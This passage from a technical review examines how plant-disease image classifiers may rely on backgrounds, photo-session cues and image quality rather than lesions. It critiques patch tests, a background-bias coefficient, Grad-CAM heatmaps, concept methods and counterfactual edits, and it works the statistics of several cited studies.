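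PlantVillage leaves lie in the middle of the picture, so the centre patch usually shows leaf tissue, yet it counts towards the 12.9% like the four corners. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the patches "background-dominated". Their networks also averaged 87.5% on PlantVillage, far below the 98% that most papers report, and better-trained networks could rely on the background more or less than these did.

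### How a majority class can look like background use

Uniform chance is a poor yardstick when classes differ in size. Let pₖ be the share of test pictures that belong to class k, and qₖ the share of the network's answers that name class k. If the answers have no connection with the pictures, the expected accuracy is

accuracy = Σₖ pₖ qₖ

A classifier that gets no information from the image can still average any accuracy between the smallest and the largest class share, depending on how it guesses. Guessing uniformly among K classes gives 1/K (uniform chance), and always guessing the most common class gives that class's share (the majority baseline).

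*DeepWeeds* shows most clearly why patch accuracy should be compared with a majority baseline. Olsen, Konovalov and colleagues (2018) photographed eight weed species at eight sites in northern Australia and used a ninth class, "negative", for pictures without any of those weeds. The negative class has 9,106 of the 17,509 images, so a network that answered "negative" to every patch would score about 52.0%. The mean patch accuracy was 51.7%, which is 40.6 points above random guessing among nine classes but slightly below the majority baseline.

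"Negative" is also a sensible answer for a small patch of grass or soil, since the patch contains no weed. A network that had learned the task perfectly might give the same answer.

The collection still has background bias. All 1,031 parkinsonia pictures come from one site and all but two of the 1,074 Siam weed pictures come from another, so a network that recognised the site could narrow down the species considerably. The patch accuracy would not reveal this bias. Olsen and colleagues took about as many negative pictures as weed pictures at each site to discourage networks from learning the scenery, and "negative" is the largest class at all eight sites. Even a network that recognised every site from a corner patch would therefore be most accurate if it always predicted "negative".

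Dalal and colleagues knew that class sizes might matter, and ran two further checks on the four datasets they had rated high. The first used macro-averaged scores, including recall, which is the share of a class's pictures that the network labels correctly. If the network's answers are unrelated to the pictures, the recall for each class is qₖ. Because the qₖ add up to 1, their average is 1/K whatever the class sizes. Macro recall stayed close to 1/K on both datasets, which is 11% for DeepWeeds patches and 20% for Cassava, so most of Cassava's margin of 13.6 points also seems to come from the common classes.

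For the second check, they randomly removed test pictures until every class was as small as the smallest. On DeepWeeds, performance fell to about chance. On Cassava, ResNet50V2 still did better than chance, with a macro-averaged precision of about 36% at some positions. This is the share of predictions for each class that are correct, averaged over the classes. InceptionV3 was barely above chance, and the other two networks were near or below chance on most measures.

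The weed datasets show how misleading the first ranking was. WeedCrop, which has two classes, had the largest margin, with 91.1% accuracy on patches against a uniform chance of 50%. After balancing, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 had an accuracy of almost exactly 50%, a precision of 25% and an F1 of 33%, which are the values a model gets by giving the same answer for every picture. The macro-averaged F1 that Dalal and colleagues report for random guessing, 38.7%, also implies that the larger class makes up about 93% of the test pictures, so always naming that class would beat the 91.1%. DenseNet121 and VGG16 kept some signal, but the balanced test had only around 40 pictures per class, chosen in a single random draw.

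OpenSprayer, an image set for deciding where to spray weeds, is the opposite case. The same calculation puts its larger class at about 81%, above the mean patch accuracy of 70.2%, yet all four networks remained well above chance after balancing. A score below the majority baseline therefore can't demonstrate background use, but it doesn't rule it out either.

Neither check was run on PlantVillage, Sugarcane or PlantDoc. This matters most for PlantVillage, which Dalal and colleagues list as 54,000 images in 15 classes. Those figures do not match, because the full collection has 38 classes and the widely used 15-class selection of pepper, potato and tomato has 20,638 images. In that selection, the largest class, tomato yellow leaf curl virus, makes up 15.5% of the images. The mean patch accuracy of 12.9% is nearly double uniform chance but lower than a model would score by always guessing that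 class. At least one network reached 19.1% at one patch position, which the class sizes cannot explain, though that patch may have been the central one, which contained leaf.

The same caution applies to *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis of Cancer* (2026), from the same research group. It compares patch accuracy on a two-class breast cancer dataset with 50%, which is the correct chance level only if both classes are equally common or the networks predict them equally often.

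In the four disease collections, the evidence that models use the background is fairly good for one network on Cassava, inconclusive for PlantVillage and Sugarcane, and absent for PlantDoc. This is weaker evidence than the headline of "six of the eight" datasets suggests.

### Leaf-only and background-only pictures

*Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, by Majed Molhi, Nishi Gupta and Ali Algumaei, blacks out the leaf and keeps the whole background, whereas a test that shows only a small patch removes nearly all of the background along with the leaf. The study used the 15-class selection of PlantVillage and combined the test with a training method meant to make the network ignore backgrounds.

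The method begins with a mask that marks which pixels belong to the leaf. A script converts each picture to hue, saturation and brightness, keeps the pixels that fall within fixed ranges of all three, and tidies the result. From the mask it produces three altered versions of a picture:

- leaf-only, with the background in black;
- random-background, with blurred random noise behind the leaf;
- background-only, with the leaf area in black.

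The team trained EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, in two stages. In the first, they trained it on original pictures for up to 15 passes. In the second, they adjusted its last layers for two more passes on originals, then unfroze the last 40 layers and trained for up to eight passes on batches split equally among original, leaf-only and random-background pictures. Two thirds of each batch therefore lacked the real background, so relying on it could not lower the loss on those pictures. Training included no background-only pictures.

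The finished network gave these results on 3,109 test pictures:

| Test pictures | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.97 | 99.01 |
| Leaf-only | 96.62 | 96.35 |
| Background-only | 23.58 | 25.90 |

The network's macro F1 of 25.9% on the background-only images means its correct answers were spread over many classes. Always naming the largest class would give 15.5% accuracy and a macro F1 of about 2%. The network was therefore getting information from these images, and its score was not a majority-class effect like the one in DeepWeeds.

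It is less clear that the information came from the background. Blacking out the leaf still shows its outline, and Molhi and colleagues concede that outlines may have helped. The shape of a leaf can identify the crop, and some diseases, such as leaf curl virus, change that shape. Perfect crop recognition alone would give about 57% accuracy on the full collection and about 28% on these 15 classes, which is more than the network scored. But its macro F1 on these classes would be only about 11%, so crop recognition alone does not account for the result.

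A worse fault is that the masks may treat lesions as background. A colour range that fits green leaves will tend to miss brown spots and yellow patches, and Molhi and colleagues note that their masks may be unreliable on non-green or badly discoloured leaves. Where a mask misses a lesion, the lesion appears in the background-only picture and leaves a lesion-shaped hole in the leaf-only picture. They argue that comparisons remain valid because they used the same masks in every condition. That would be true if the errors affected all conditions alike, but a missed lesion moves evidence of disease from the leaf-only picture to the background-only picture.

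A larger gap in the study concerns its claim of reduced bias, which requires background-only scores from both before and after the second stage. Molhi and colleagues report the first-stage network's accuracy only on original pictures (99.13% in their text, 99.58% in their table). A first-stage score of 60% on backgrounds would mean the treatment worked very well, while 23% would mean it did nothing. The accompanying code release, *majedmolhi/plant-disease-background-bias* (2026), includes both the first-stage training and the three-condition test, so the missing comparison should be easy to run, but the release's description doesn't include that score either.

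Xiao and colleagues did make this comparison for their everyday photographs. When tested on backgrounds alone, a network trained on objects pasted onto random backgrounds scored about 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing, while one trained the ordinary way on the nine classes scored over 40%. It is therefore plausible that mixed backgrounds help with leaves too, but these results don't show whether they did in this case.

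### The Background Bias Coefficient

Molhi and colleagues sum up their test in one number, the Background Bias Coefficient (BBC). Despite the name, a higher value means less reliance on the background:

BBC = (original accuracy − background-only accuracy) / original accuracy

BBC = (98.97 − 23.58) / 98.97 = 0.762

They interpret this to mean that about 76.2% of the network's predictive ability comes from features of the leaf and the remaining 23.8% from the background.

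This reading does not account for chance, because a network that learned nothing from backgrounds would still classify some of them correctly. If it guessed uniformly over the 15 classes, its BBC would be 0.933, not 1. With two equally common classes and perfect accuracy on the originals, the BBC would be 0.5, and half of the network's ability would seem to come from backgrounds it could not use at all. BBC values are therefore not comparable between datasets with different numbers of classes.

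Subtracting uniform chance, c = 6.67%, from both accuracies removes this part of the problem:

background share = (23.58 − 6.67) / (98.97 − 6.67) = 0.183

Background-only images therefore give about 18% of the network's advantage over uniform random guessing, and about 10% of its advantage over always guessing the most common class, which is 15.5% accurate.

The corrected figure means that the network recovers 18% of its advantage when the leaf is hidden, but it leaves open how much the background contributes when the leaf is visible. Even this figure is not really a share, because the same calculation for the leaf-only pictures gives 97%, and the two add up to 115%. The total can exceed 100% because the leaf and the background can each be enough to identify the same picture.

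### Why PlantVillage gives 49%, 23.6% and 12.9%

Three studies have now reported background accuracies for PlantVillage, and they differ by a factor of almost four:

| Study | Classes | Training input | Test input | Accuracy (%) | Uniform chance (%) | Largest class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan | 38 | Eight edge pixels | Eight edge pixels | 49.0 | 2.6 | 10.1 |
| Molhi and colleagues | 15 | Originals, leaf-only and random-background pictures | Whole background, leaf in black | 23.6 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
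| Dalal and colleagues | 15 | Originals | One small patch, enlarged | 12.9 (mean of 20 results) | 6.7 | 15.5 (if they used the common selection) |

The figures do not contradict each other. Noyan trained the model only on the kind of input used in its test, so the 49.0% indicates how much information the eight pixels contain. The other two models also learned from leaves and were then tested on an unfamiliar kind of image. Molhi and colleagues had also trained theirs to work without the real background. Dalal and colleagues tested theirs on a single patch, which cannot show differences between one side of the image and the other, whereas Noyan's pixels came from all around the edge.

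The classes also differ. Having fewer classes normally makes guessing easier, but ten of these 15 are tomato, so knowing the crop helps only about half as much as it does with all 38. If PlantVillage backgrounds mainly distinguish crops, even Noyan's method should score much lower on the 15 classes than on all 38.

To find out how much of the information in the backgrounds an ordinary network uses, researchers would have to train one model on backgrounds and another on the original images, with the same classes and data split, and test both on the same backgrounds.

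### What a partial picture cannot show

A network trained only on whole images may respond oddly to a partial one, for reasons unrelated to the missing part. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and tested ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the results. Its predictions shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which resemble the pattern of black squares. The predictions changed quickly even when the squares covered the least relevant parts of the image. Once a quarter of the image was black, they were largely unrelated to its content. Retraining the network with half of the squares blacked out at random reduced the effect.

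A poor score on backgrounds can therefore mean that the network does not use them, or that the blacked-out leaf disrupted its predictions. The mixed training of Molhi and colleagues only partly guards against this disruption, because it included leaves surrounded by black but not paper surrounding a black leaf.

Enlarging the patch causes a similar problem. Stretching it from 20 pixels to 224 magnifies it about 11 times in each direction. Its average colour survives, but paper grain or soil texture becomes broad, smooth blotches that no longer match a filter for fine texture. The patch test of Dalal and colleagues is probably fairly sensitive to colour casts and much less sensitive to texture, sharpness or noise, so their result for PlantDoc may understate how much the model uses the background.

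Some cues also exist only in the whole picture. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes such cues in sentence pairs, where adding a single word from the hidden sentence was enough to solve 15% of the examples that had looked free of accidental cues. In plant photographs, the contrast between a leaf and the paper behind it might be a similar cue. If leaves looked dark against the paper in one session and pale in another, a network could learn the contrast, and neither the leaf nor the paper alone would reveal it.

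A high score on backgrounds alone shows that the network has learned to associate backgrounds with diseases, but not how often that association decides a diagnosis. In the version of the two-disease example where the lesion cue always outweighs the sheet, a network that had learned both cues would still be right 90% of the time when it saw only the sheet. Measuring how often the background decides the diagnosis requires changing the background while keeping the leaf in place.

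The network of Molhi and colleagues reached 96.62% accuracy on leaf-only pictures after training on the same kind of picture. This shows that it can classify the pictures without the background, but not that it looks at lesions. The pictures still contain the leaf's shape, its veins and traces of the photo session, and the edge of the mask may outline spots that the colour ranges missed. Neither study tested pictures with the lesions hidden and the rest of the leaf visible. If accuracy stayed high in that test, the network would have to be using something other than the visible disease.

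## Attribution maps and what they can and cannot reveal

Hiding the leaf shows how well a network can classify without it, but growers photograph whole leaves. An attribution map is made from the intact photograph and estimates how much each region contributed to the network's output. Researchers usually draw it as a heatmap over the photograph, with warm colours marking large contributions. Papers on plant disease often present these heatmaps as evidence that a classifier relies on lesions. The most widely used method is gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM).

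### How Grad-CAM works

Grad-CAM starts from the last convolutional layer, which outputs a stack of feature maps, one for each filter (2,048 in a ResNet-50). Let Aᵏ(i, j) be the value of map k at row i and column j, and let z(c) be the score of class c. Hoang, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of lightweight deep learning models for tomato disease classification*, set out the calculation. Back-propagation gives the gradient of z(c) for every value in every map, meaning how fast the score would rise if that value rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over the H × W positions of a map gives one weight per map:

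α(k) = (1/HW) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂z(c)/∂Aᵏ(i, j)

The method then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps up and sets negative values to zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ α(k) Aᵏ(i, j))

The heatmap keeps only the positions that raise the score of class c. It omits evidence against the class, so it won't show a region that nearly changed the prediction to another disease.

In some networks, including Toda and Okura's, the result has an exact meaning. The class weights apply directly to the averaged feature maps, so the gradient is the same at every position of a map, and α(k) is the class weight divided by HW. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the result sums to z(c), apart from a constant, so each value is its position's contribution to the score. This is class activation mapping, the older method that Grad-CAM extends to other network designs. If more layers follow the averaging, the values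 only approximate these contributions.

### Forty-nine cells

A ResNet-50 halves the resolution of the picture five times, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels produces a heatmap of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. Software then enlarges the heatmap to the size of the photograph and smooths the steps between cells, which makes it look far more precise than it is.

Suppose a leaf 10 cm long spans 200 pixels. Each 32-by-32-pixel cell of the attribution map then covers 16 mm of leaf in each direction. A spot 3 mm across covers about 28 of the cell's 1,024 pixels, or less than 3%. A highlighted cell may contain several spots, the healthy tissue between them and, at the leaf's edge, some of the background paper.

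The cells are also not fully separate, because every layer combines neighbouring values from the layer before. By the end of a ResNet-50, a value at one position can depend on pixels anywhere in the picture, although nearby pixels usually count most. A warm cell over a lesion therefore shows where the evidence is in the last layer, but that evidence may have come partly from other parts of the picture.

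### Turning a map into a measurement

To compare networks, researchers need a number. The simplest one is the share of the attribution that falls inside a mask M:

share = Σ L inside M / Σ L over the whole picture

The baseline for the share of attribution inside a mask is the mask's share of the image area. If the leaf fills 70% of the image, a uniform map puts 70% of its attribution on the leaf.

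A leaf mask can only test whether a classifier uses the background. Testing whether it uses the lesions requires a lesion mask, which someone who knows the disease has to draw. Healthy leaves have no lesions to mask. Some teams also use masks during training to penalise attribution in the wrong place.

The other common number is the overlap score. It keeps only the cells above a threshold, for example half the maximum, and compares the remaining area B with the mask:

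overlap = area of (B and M) / area of (B or M)

Muthireddy and Jawahar, in *Plant Disease Classification Using Hybrid Features* (2022), applied this to PlantVillage early on. They took leaf masks from the segmented version of the collection and trained five networks separately on the colour and segmented pictures. Four were ResNets of different depths, and the fifth was a hybrid, an Inception-V3 network that also received 258 hand-designed measurements of colour, shape and texture.

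| Network | Accuracy, colour (%) | Overlap, colour | Overlap, segmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.57 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.61 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-101 | 99.71 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-152 | 99.74 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Inception-V3 hybrid | 99.73 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Networks with almost the same accuracy can evidently produce very different maps. Muthireddy and Jawahar concluded that the deeper ResNets relied heavily on the background, and some of their example heatmaps do highlight mostly the paper behind the leaf.

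ResNet-50's low overlap scores on the colour pictures can't be attributed to the background paper without further evidence. Overlap with a leaf mask penalises a narrow focus as well as a wrong one. A heatmap that exactly covered a lesion on a tenth of the leaf would score only 0.1, even though it marked the diseased tissue correctly. ResNet-50 also scored only 0.09 on the segmented pictures, which have black backgrounds with no paper colour or texture to exploit, though it may have used the outline of the leaf.

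The hybrid has the best overlap score, but Grad-CAM leaves out its 258 extra measurements because they skip the convolutional layers and go straight into the final ones. Of these, 120 describe colour, apparently over the whole picture, including the background paper. The hybrid could therefore be using the background without the heatmap showing it.

### Comparing three models across a dataset

Individual heatmaps are hard to judge when the suspected cue is spread over the picture or invisible to people. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a method called OSCAR that compares attribution over a whole test set and needs no masks. It uses three models:

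- the model under test;
- a baseline for the same task, trained on data in which the suspected cue and the label are roughly unrelated;
- a model trained to predict the suspected cue itself.

The method divides every picture into the same regions and averages the attribution within each. It ranks each picture's regions by importance, then takes each region's median rank over the test set to produce one ranking per model. Finally, it calculates a partial correlation, which measures how closely the rankings of the tested model and the cue model agree after removing from both the part that the baseline's ranking predicts.

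Achara and colleagues tried this on portraits, chest X-rays and brain scans. For the portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender. In the biased training set, 9,950 of the 10,000 pictures showed a blond woman or a man who was not blond. The partial correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the network and the choice of regions. It fell below zero as the team replaced these pictures with exceptions to the pattern, up to 40% of the training set. On the X-rays, where the cue was the patient's sex, the correlation started between 0.76 and 0.92 and fell towards zero.

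Achara and colleagues also tested whether the regions mattered. In the portrait networks, they reduced the influence of regions associated with gender and strengthened those associated with hair. For the ResNet-50, accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of hair and gender rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they made the same adjustments in the wrong places, it averaged 21.1%. On the X-rays, one network improved slightly and the other got slightly worse. They suggest that the evidence for the illness is harder to target because its position varies from one X-ray to the next.

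Nobody seems to have tried OSCAR on crops. The suspected cue could be the camera or the photo session, but a team would need to have it recorded for every picture, with enough variety to train the baseline. Kang found that the pictures of some diseases were all taken on a single date, so no selection of them could provide that variety. The regions must also line up from picture to picture. PlantVillage's upright single leaves might line up well enough, but field photographs would not.

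Comparing the ranks of regions cannot detect a colour cast that adds the same amount to every region, because the order of the regions stays the same.

### Background colour as a concept

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which property of those parts mattered. If it highlights the background paper, the classifier might be using the paper's colour, its texture or the shadow on it. Concept-based methods try to identify the property.

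*Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification* (Amara, König-Ries and Samuel, 2024) applied automated concept identification to an Inception-V3 network with 95% test accuracy on PlantVillage. The method cut the pictures in a class into segments of similar colour and texture, at three levels of detail. It enlarged each segment to the network's input size and recorded the activations (the output values) of one layer. It then grouped segments with similar activations and dropped the outliers. Each group, such as brown spots or purple paper, served as a concept.

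The next stage, known as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures whether a concept pushes the network towards a class. A linear classifier learns to separate the concept's activations from those of random segments. The vector v at right angles to the boundary between them points towards the concept. For a picture x with activations f(x), the sensitivity of the class score h is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

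The TCAV score is the share of pictures in the class for which S(x) is positive. A score of 1 means that a small step towards the concept would raise the class score for every picture in the class. A significance test compares this score with scores from random groups of segments.

For many diseases, the highest-scoring concepts were spots, blotches and discoloured tissue, and for healthy leaves they included vein patterns. But the concepts for two diseases included background colour, with light purple paper for apple scab and darker grey-brown paper for spider mite damage on tomato. Shadows on the paper scored highly for apple black rot and for healthy tomato and blueberry leaves. In the classes with the lowest recall or F1, the highest-scoring concepts were mostly background. Possibly the network relies on the paper when it has learned too little about the lesions, but Amara and colleagues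 only illustrate the pattern with examples and do not test it.

These results are more specific than a heatmap, and they agree with Noyan's finding that PlantVillage's edge pixels carry information about the class. But they do not show that purple paper determines a diagnosis. The TCAV score is the fraction of pictures with positive sensitivity to a concept, however small, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture scores 1. An isolated piece of paper, stretched to fill the input, is also unlike anything in the training set. Amara and colleagues did not place scab leaves on grey-brown paper to see whether the answers changed.

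### What individual neurons respond to

In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (November 2026), Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi examined networks from the patch study by Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues to find which visual properties of the small patches activate individual neurons. They defined a neuron as one feature map averaged over the patch. They tested four network designs on five datasets, at three depths and five patch positions.

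For each patch, a program computed 338 measurements in 13 families, such as edge strength and coarseness of texture. For each neuron, another program compared patches that activated it strongly with patches that activated it weakly, and searched for a rule that separated them, such as a measurement falling within a certain range. The team then tested the rule on the 30% of patches they had held back. They counted a neuron-feature pair as validated if patches that fitted the rule activated the neuron significantly more than other patches did (p < 0.05) and the difference was at least medium in size.

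Of the 48,013 pairs that reached this test, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. If the rules had been worthless, at most about 5% should have passed the significance threshold by chance. Pairs passed most often in the middle layers (40.2% on average) and least often in the deepest layers (12.0%), which are closest to the decision and which Grad-CAM normally uses.

The dataset comparison bears most directly on shortcuts:

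| Dataset | Patch accuracy above uniform chance (points) | Neuron-feature pairs validated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 | 29.0 |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 | 22.0 |
| Cassava | 13.6 | 19.2 |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 | 40.5 |
| Oxford-102 flowers | 0.7 | 28.0 |

Datasets on which the networks seemed to rely more on the background did not have more interpretable neurons. The rank correlation between the columns is −0.1, although five datasets are too few to rule out a real relationship. The first column is also a poor measure of background use, because it doesn't account for class sizes, and a better measure might rank the datasets differently.

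The study also left out colour and overall brightness, the properties that matter most for a coloured backing sheet. The team used a language model to match families of measurements to layers, and the model assigned these two only to early layers, which the study did not examine. The datasets did not include PlantVillage. Dalal and colleagues state that their associations do not establish which features influence the classification. For example, a neuron may respond reliably to coarse texture but have almost no effect on the classification.

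### Covering the warmest regions

Covering the regions that a heatmap highlights can test whether they influence the network's answer. Hoang and colleagues did this with seven networks trained on PlantVillage's tomato leaves, which have nine disease or pest classes and a healthy class. They covered the regions that Grad-CAM ranked highest, apparently the top 30%, and compared each network's confidence in its answer before and after. DenseNet121's confidence fell from 0.9988 to 0.0006. Across the seven networks, the drop ranged from 0.943 to 0.9995.

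They take this as proof that the Grad-CAM explanations are "completely accurate" and that their preferred network's decisions depend heavily on disease-related regions. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that something in the covered area matters to the network. If a network recognised a disease by the colour of the paper along the leaf's edge, Grad-CAM would mark the edge, and covering it would remove the cue and make confidence collapse in the same way. In a close-up of one leaf, a covered area of 30% would include veins, healthy tissue and part of the outline as well as any lesions.

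Even the narrower claim needs a control that the paper does not report, in which a mask of the same size covers a random part of the picture. Jain and colleagues showed with black squares that a mask can change a network's predictions even where it hides nothing relevant. The size of the drop is also a little suspicious. A network that had only lost its evidence would probably spread its probability over the ten classes, leaving around 0.1 for the original answer. In all seven cases that probability fell to about 0.02 or less, so the predictions had shifted confidently to other classes. The masked pictures may have resembled another class, or the mask itself may have caused the change.

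Testing whether a classifier relies on lesions would require covering only the lesions in some pictures and an equal area of healthy leaf in others. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their separate measure of the maps' stability does not show whether the maps match the diseased regions.

### Why a heatmap on the lesion does not rule out a quality cue

A good enough attribution map could in principle show whether a classifier relies on the leaf or on the background paper, because they occupy different parts of the image. Blur, noise and colour casts also affect the lesion, so a heatmap centred on the lesion cannot show whether the classifier relies on the disease, the image quality, or both.

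Suppose a lesion occupies two of the 49 cells in a ResNet-50's map and adds 10 units to the class score in each, while a colour cast typical of that disease's photo session adds 1 unit in every cell. The lesion contributes 20 units and the cast 49, so the cast accounts for 71% of the score. Yet the map has a value of 11 in the two lesion cells and 1 everywhere else. When the map is scaled to a maximum of 1 for display, the lesion cells appear at full intensity and the rest at 0.09, which is too faint to notice.

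Measurements from such a map depend on how the software processes it. With a threshold at half the maximum, only the lesion cells remain, and they overlap perfectly with the lesion mask. Without the threshold, the share of attribution inside the mask is 22 out of 69, or 32%, which might suggest that the classifier relies on the background. But if the software first subtracts the map's lowest value from every cell, a common way to rescale a heatmap, this share becomes 100%.

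Sharpness is even harder to separate from the disease, because it is visible only where brightness changes, and on a smooth leaf the most abrupt changes are often at the edges of spots. If the pictures of one disease were in better focus than the others, a network could learn to treat crisp spot edges as a sign of that disease. Its heatmap would then highlight the lesions, but the network might classify a blurred photograph of the same disease differently, and no one could have predicted this from the original heatmap.

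To find out which property of a lesion a network used, researchers have to change that property while keeping the lesion in place. An expert-drawn lesion mask or a finer attribution map does not show which property it was.

### Chosen examples and sanity checks

Most papers print only a handful of heatmaps, so it matters a great deal how the authors chose them. Suppose a network's map falls on the lesion in 60% of photographs. In a random draw of six photographs, all six maps would fall on the lesion less than 5% of the time (0.6⁶ = 0.047), so six good maps would be fair evidence that the true rate is higher than 60%. But an author who browses the test set can find six good maps for almost any network. Authors could solve most of this problem by fixing a rule in advance for choosing examples, both correctly and incorrectly classified. Amara and colleagues at least randomly selected the segments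 that illustrate each concept.

Attribution maps can also fail to reflect what the network learned. A common check is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again, which should change it completely. Guided backpropagation, an older method that produces finely detailed maps, is known to fail this check. Its maps stay much the same because they mostly trace edges in the photograph. Grad-CAM has done better, but passing the check only shows that the map depends on the training.

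Small changes to the picture can change a map too. Hoang and colleagues added random noise to each of 50 test pictures ten times and measured how similar the resulting maps were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Depending on the network, Grad-CAM scored 0.94 to 0.97 with the faintest noise and 0.29 to 0.35 with noise ten times as strong. Some of that drop may be legitimate, since the noise can also change the network's answers. A high score would not prove much either, because a method that highlighted the same central area in every picture would score 1.

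Researchers who still use the maps mostly accept these limits. Achara and colleagues concede that any audit based on attribution depends on the quality of the maps. They address instability by averaging over regions and whole test sets, and their partial correlations stayed steady when they retrained the portrait models from different random starts. Lilhore, Rexy and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-enhanced YOLOv8n-CLS for lightweight and efficient tomato leaf disease classification*, used Grad-CAM alongside repeated data splits and tests between two tomato collections. They describe the heatmaps as qualitative information that does not establish biological causality or show that the network recognises a particular pathogen.

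Used this way, a map is more useful for raising a suspicion than for dismissing one. If the warm area keeps falling on the paper behind the leaf, the team can test that cue by photographing the same leaves on another sheet. If it keeps falling on the lesions, crude reliance on the paper is less likely, but the team still has to test focus, colour and noise separately.

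## Counterfactual tests that change one factor at a time

A counterfactual test changes one factor in a photograph, such as the paper behind the leaf, and measures how the classifier's output changes. The main difficulty is keeping everything else in the photograph the same.

### Measuring the effect

Let xᵢ be an original photograph, xᵢ′ the same photograph with one factor changed, and p the probability that the classifier gives to its original answer. Over N photographs, the average effect of the change is

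effect = (1/N) Σᵢ |p(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ′)|

*DISCO* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in image models, uses this kind of average to measure how much an object's position affects a network that should judge only its size. Taking absolute values keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out. However, random disturbance then always produces an effect above zero, so the result needs to be compared with a control.

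A simpler measure is the flip rate, the share of photographs for which the classifier's answer changes, but it can miss a cue that the lesion outweighs. In the earlier example with two diseases, the best rule always followed the paper's colour, so moving every leaf to paper of the other colour would change every answer. If the lesion cue were instead right 95% of the time, the same swap would change no answers, but where the two cues had agreed, the classifier's probability for its answer would fall from 99% to 68%. A team that recorded only the answers would wrongly conclude that the paper had no influence.

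### An example with 200 leaves

Suppose a team cuts 200 leaves with early blight out of their photographs and pastes them onto backgrounds from photographs of late blight. The classifier's prediction changes for 60 of them, or 30%. Some of these changes may come from the cutting and pasting, so the team also pastes the same leaves onto backgrounds from other early blight photographs. This time 10 predictions change, or 5%. The team can attribute the difference, 25 percentage points, to the link between background and class.

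With 200 leaves, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about 18 to 32 points if the two swaps affect leaves independently of each other. The interval would be wider if the backgrounds came from only a few photo sessions, because the result would depend on those sessions.

The team should also check which diseases the classifier switched to. If 50 of the 60 changed answers became "late blight", the classifier probably associates that background with late blight. If they were spread over ten diseases, the new pictures may just have made its predictions less reliable.

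The control backgrounds should come from a different session of the same disease. If they come from the same session as the original photograph, the control replaces grey paper with the same grey paper, and the 25 points include the effect that any change of paper would have. Using a different session is impossible for the diseases in Kang's data that have only one date.

Xiao and colleagues used this design on their nine classes of everyday objects. A ResNet-50 trained on those classes was 96.3% accurate on the original pictures, 89.9% with backgrounds from the same class and 75.6% with backgrounds from random classes. With the same-class backgrounds as the control, the background effect is 14.3 points, compared with 20.7 if the original pictures are the baseline. Across all ten networks, the controlled difference ranged from 6 to 22 points.

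These are averages over random backgrounds. When Xiao and colleagues searched for the most misleading background for each object, they found one that made the network name the background's class for 87.5% of objects. Test results therefore depend heavily on how the team chooses replacement backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) moved objects onto backgrounds from increasingly dissimilar classes. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar backgrounds to the most dissimilar, and it fell in all 35 models they tested. The decline remained after they adjusted for the object's size and position and for visible seams. But a minority of backgrounds showed the opposite trend, so a test using a few hand-picked backgrounds could show either trend.

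### Four edits and their controls

A team can edit the background, the image quality or the lesion. Each edit needs a control that alters the image about as much without changing the factor being tested.

| Edit | Expected answer if the classifier relies on lesions | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Put the leaf on another class's background | Unchanged | A background from another session of the same class |
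| Give the picture another class's typical blur or colour cast | Unchanged, if the symptoms remain clear | An equally large change that is not typical of any other class |
| Replace the lesions with healthy tissue | "Healthy" | Replace an equal area of healthy tissue with other healthy tissue |
| Paste a lesion onto a healthy leaf | The lesion's disease | Paste healthy tissue from the same diseased leaf |

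A background swap keeps the original light and focus on the leaf, so it tests the background alone and may understate how much the classifier relies on the photo session as a whole. It can also put a sunlit leaf on shaded paper, a combination absent from the training data. Xiao and colleagues warn of rough edges and traces of the old background around the object. They avoided filling the holes left by objects with learned inpainting, in which a neural network generates the missing part, because the network might fill a gap in a flower with an insect. An inpainting network trained on diseased leaves could similarly add spots.

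A colour cast is fairly easy to imitate by multiplying each colour channel by a constant, if the software first undoes the brightness curve that cameras apply when they save a file. But a colour shift can also create or hide yellowing, which is a symptom of many diseases. So an expert who does not know which pictures the team edited should confirm that the diagnosis is still the same.

Blur is easy to add but hard to remove, since sharpening leaves bright and dark rims around the spots. Blurring also destroys detail, so a fall in accuracy does not by itself show that the classifier relies on image quality. Suppose the training photographs of early blight were blurrier than those of late blight. If the classifier then labels blurred late blight photographs "early blight", it might be treating blur as a sign of early blight, or it might have lost the detail it needs to recognize late blight.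 Blurring the early blight photographs further is a better test. If the classifier needs the lost detail, its confidence in "early blight" should fall, but if it treats blur as a sign of early blight, its confidence should stay the same or rise.

To equalise blur across a test set, researchers should match sharpness scores measured on bare paper or healthy tissue. Spots raise the sharpness score of a whole picture, so matching whole-picture scores would add the most blur to the most heavily spotted leaves.

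The strength of an edit can reverse its effect, so testing only one strength can give a misleading picture of the bias. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) added black frames to photographs without altering the skin lesions. Thin frames usually changed the classifier's prediction from malignant to benign, while large frames did the opposite.

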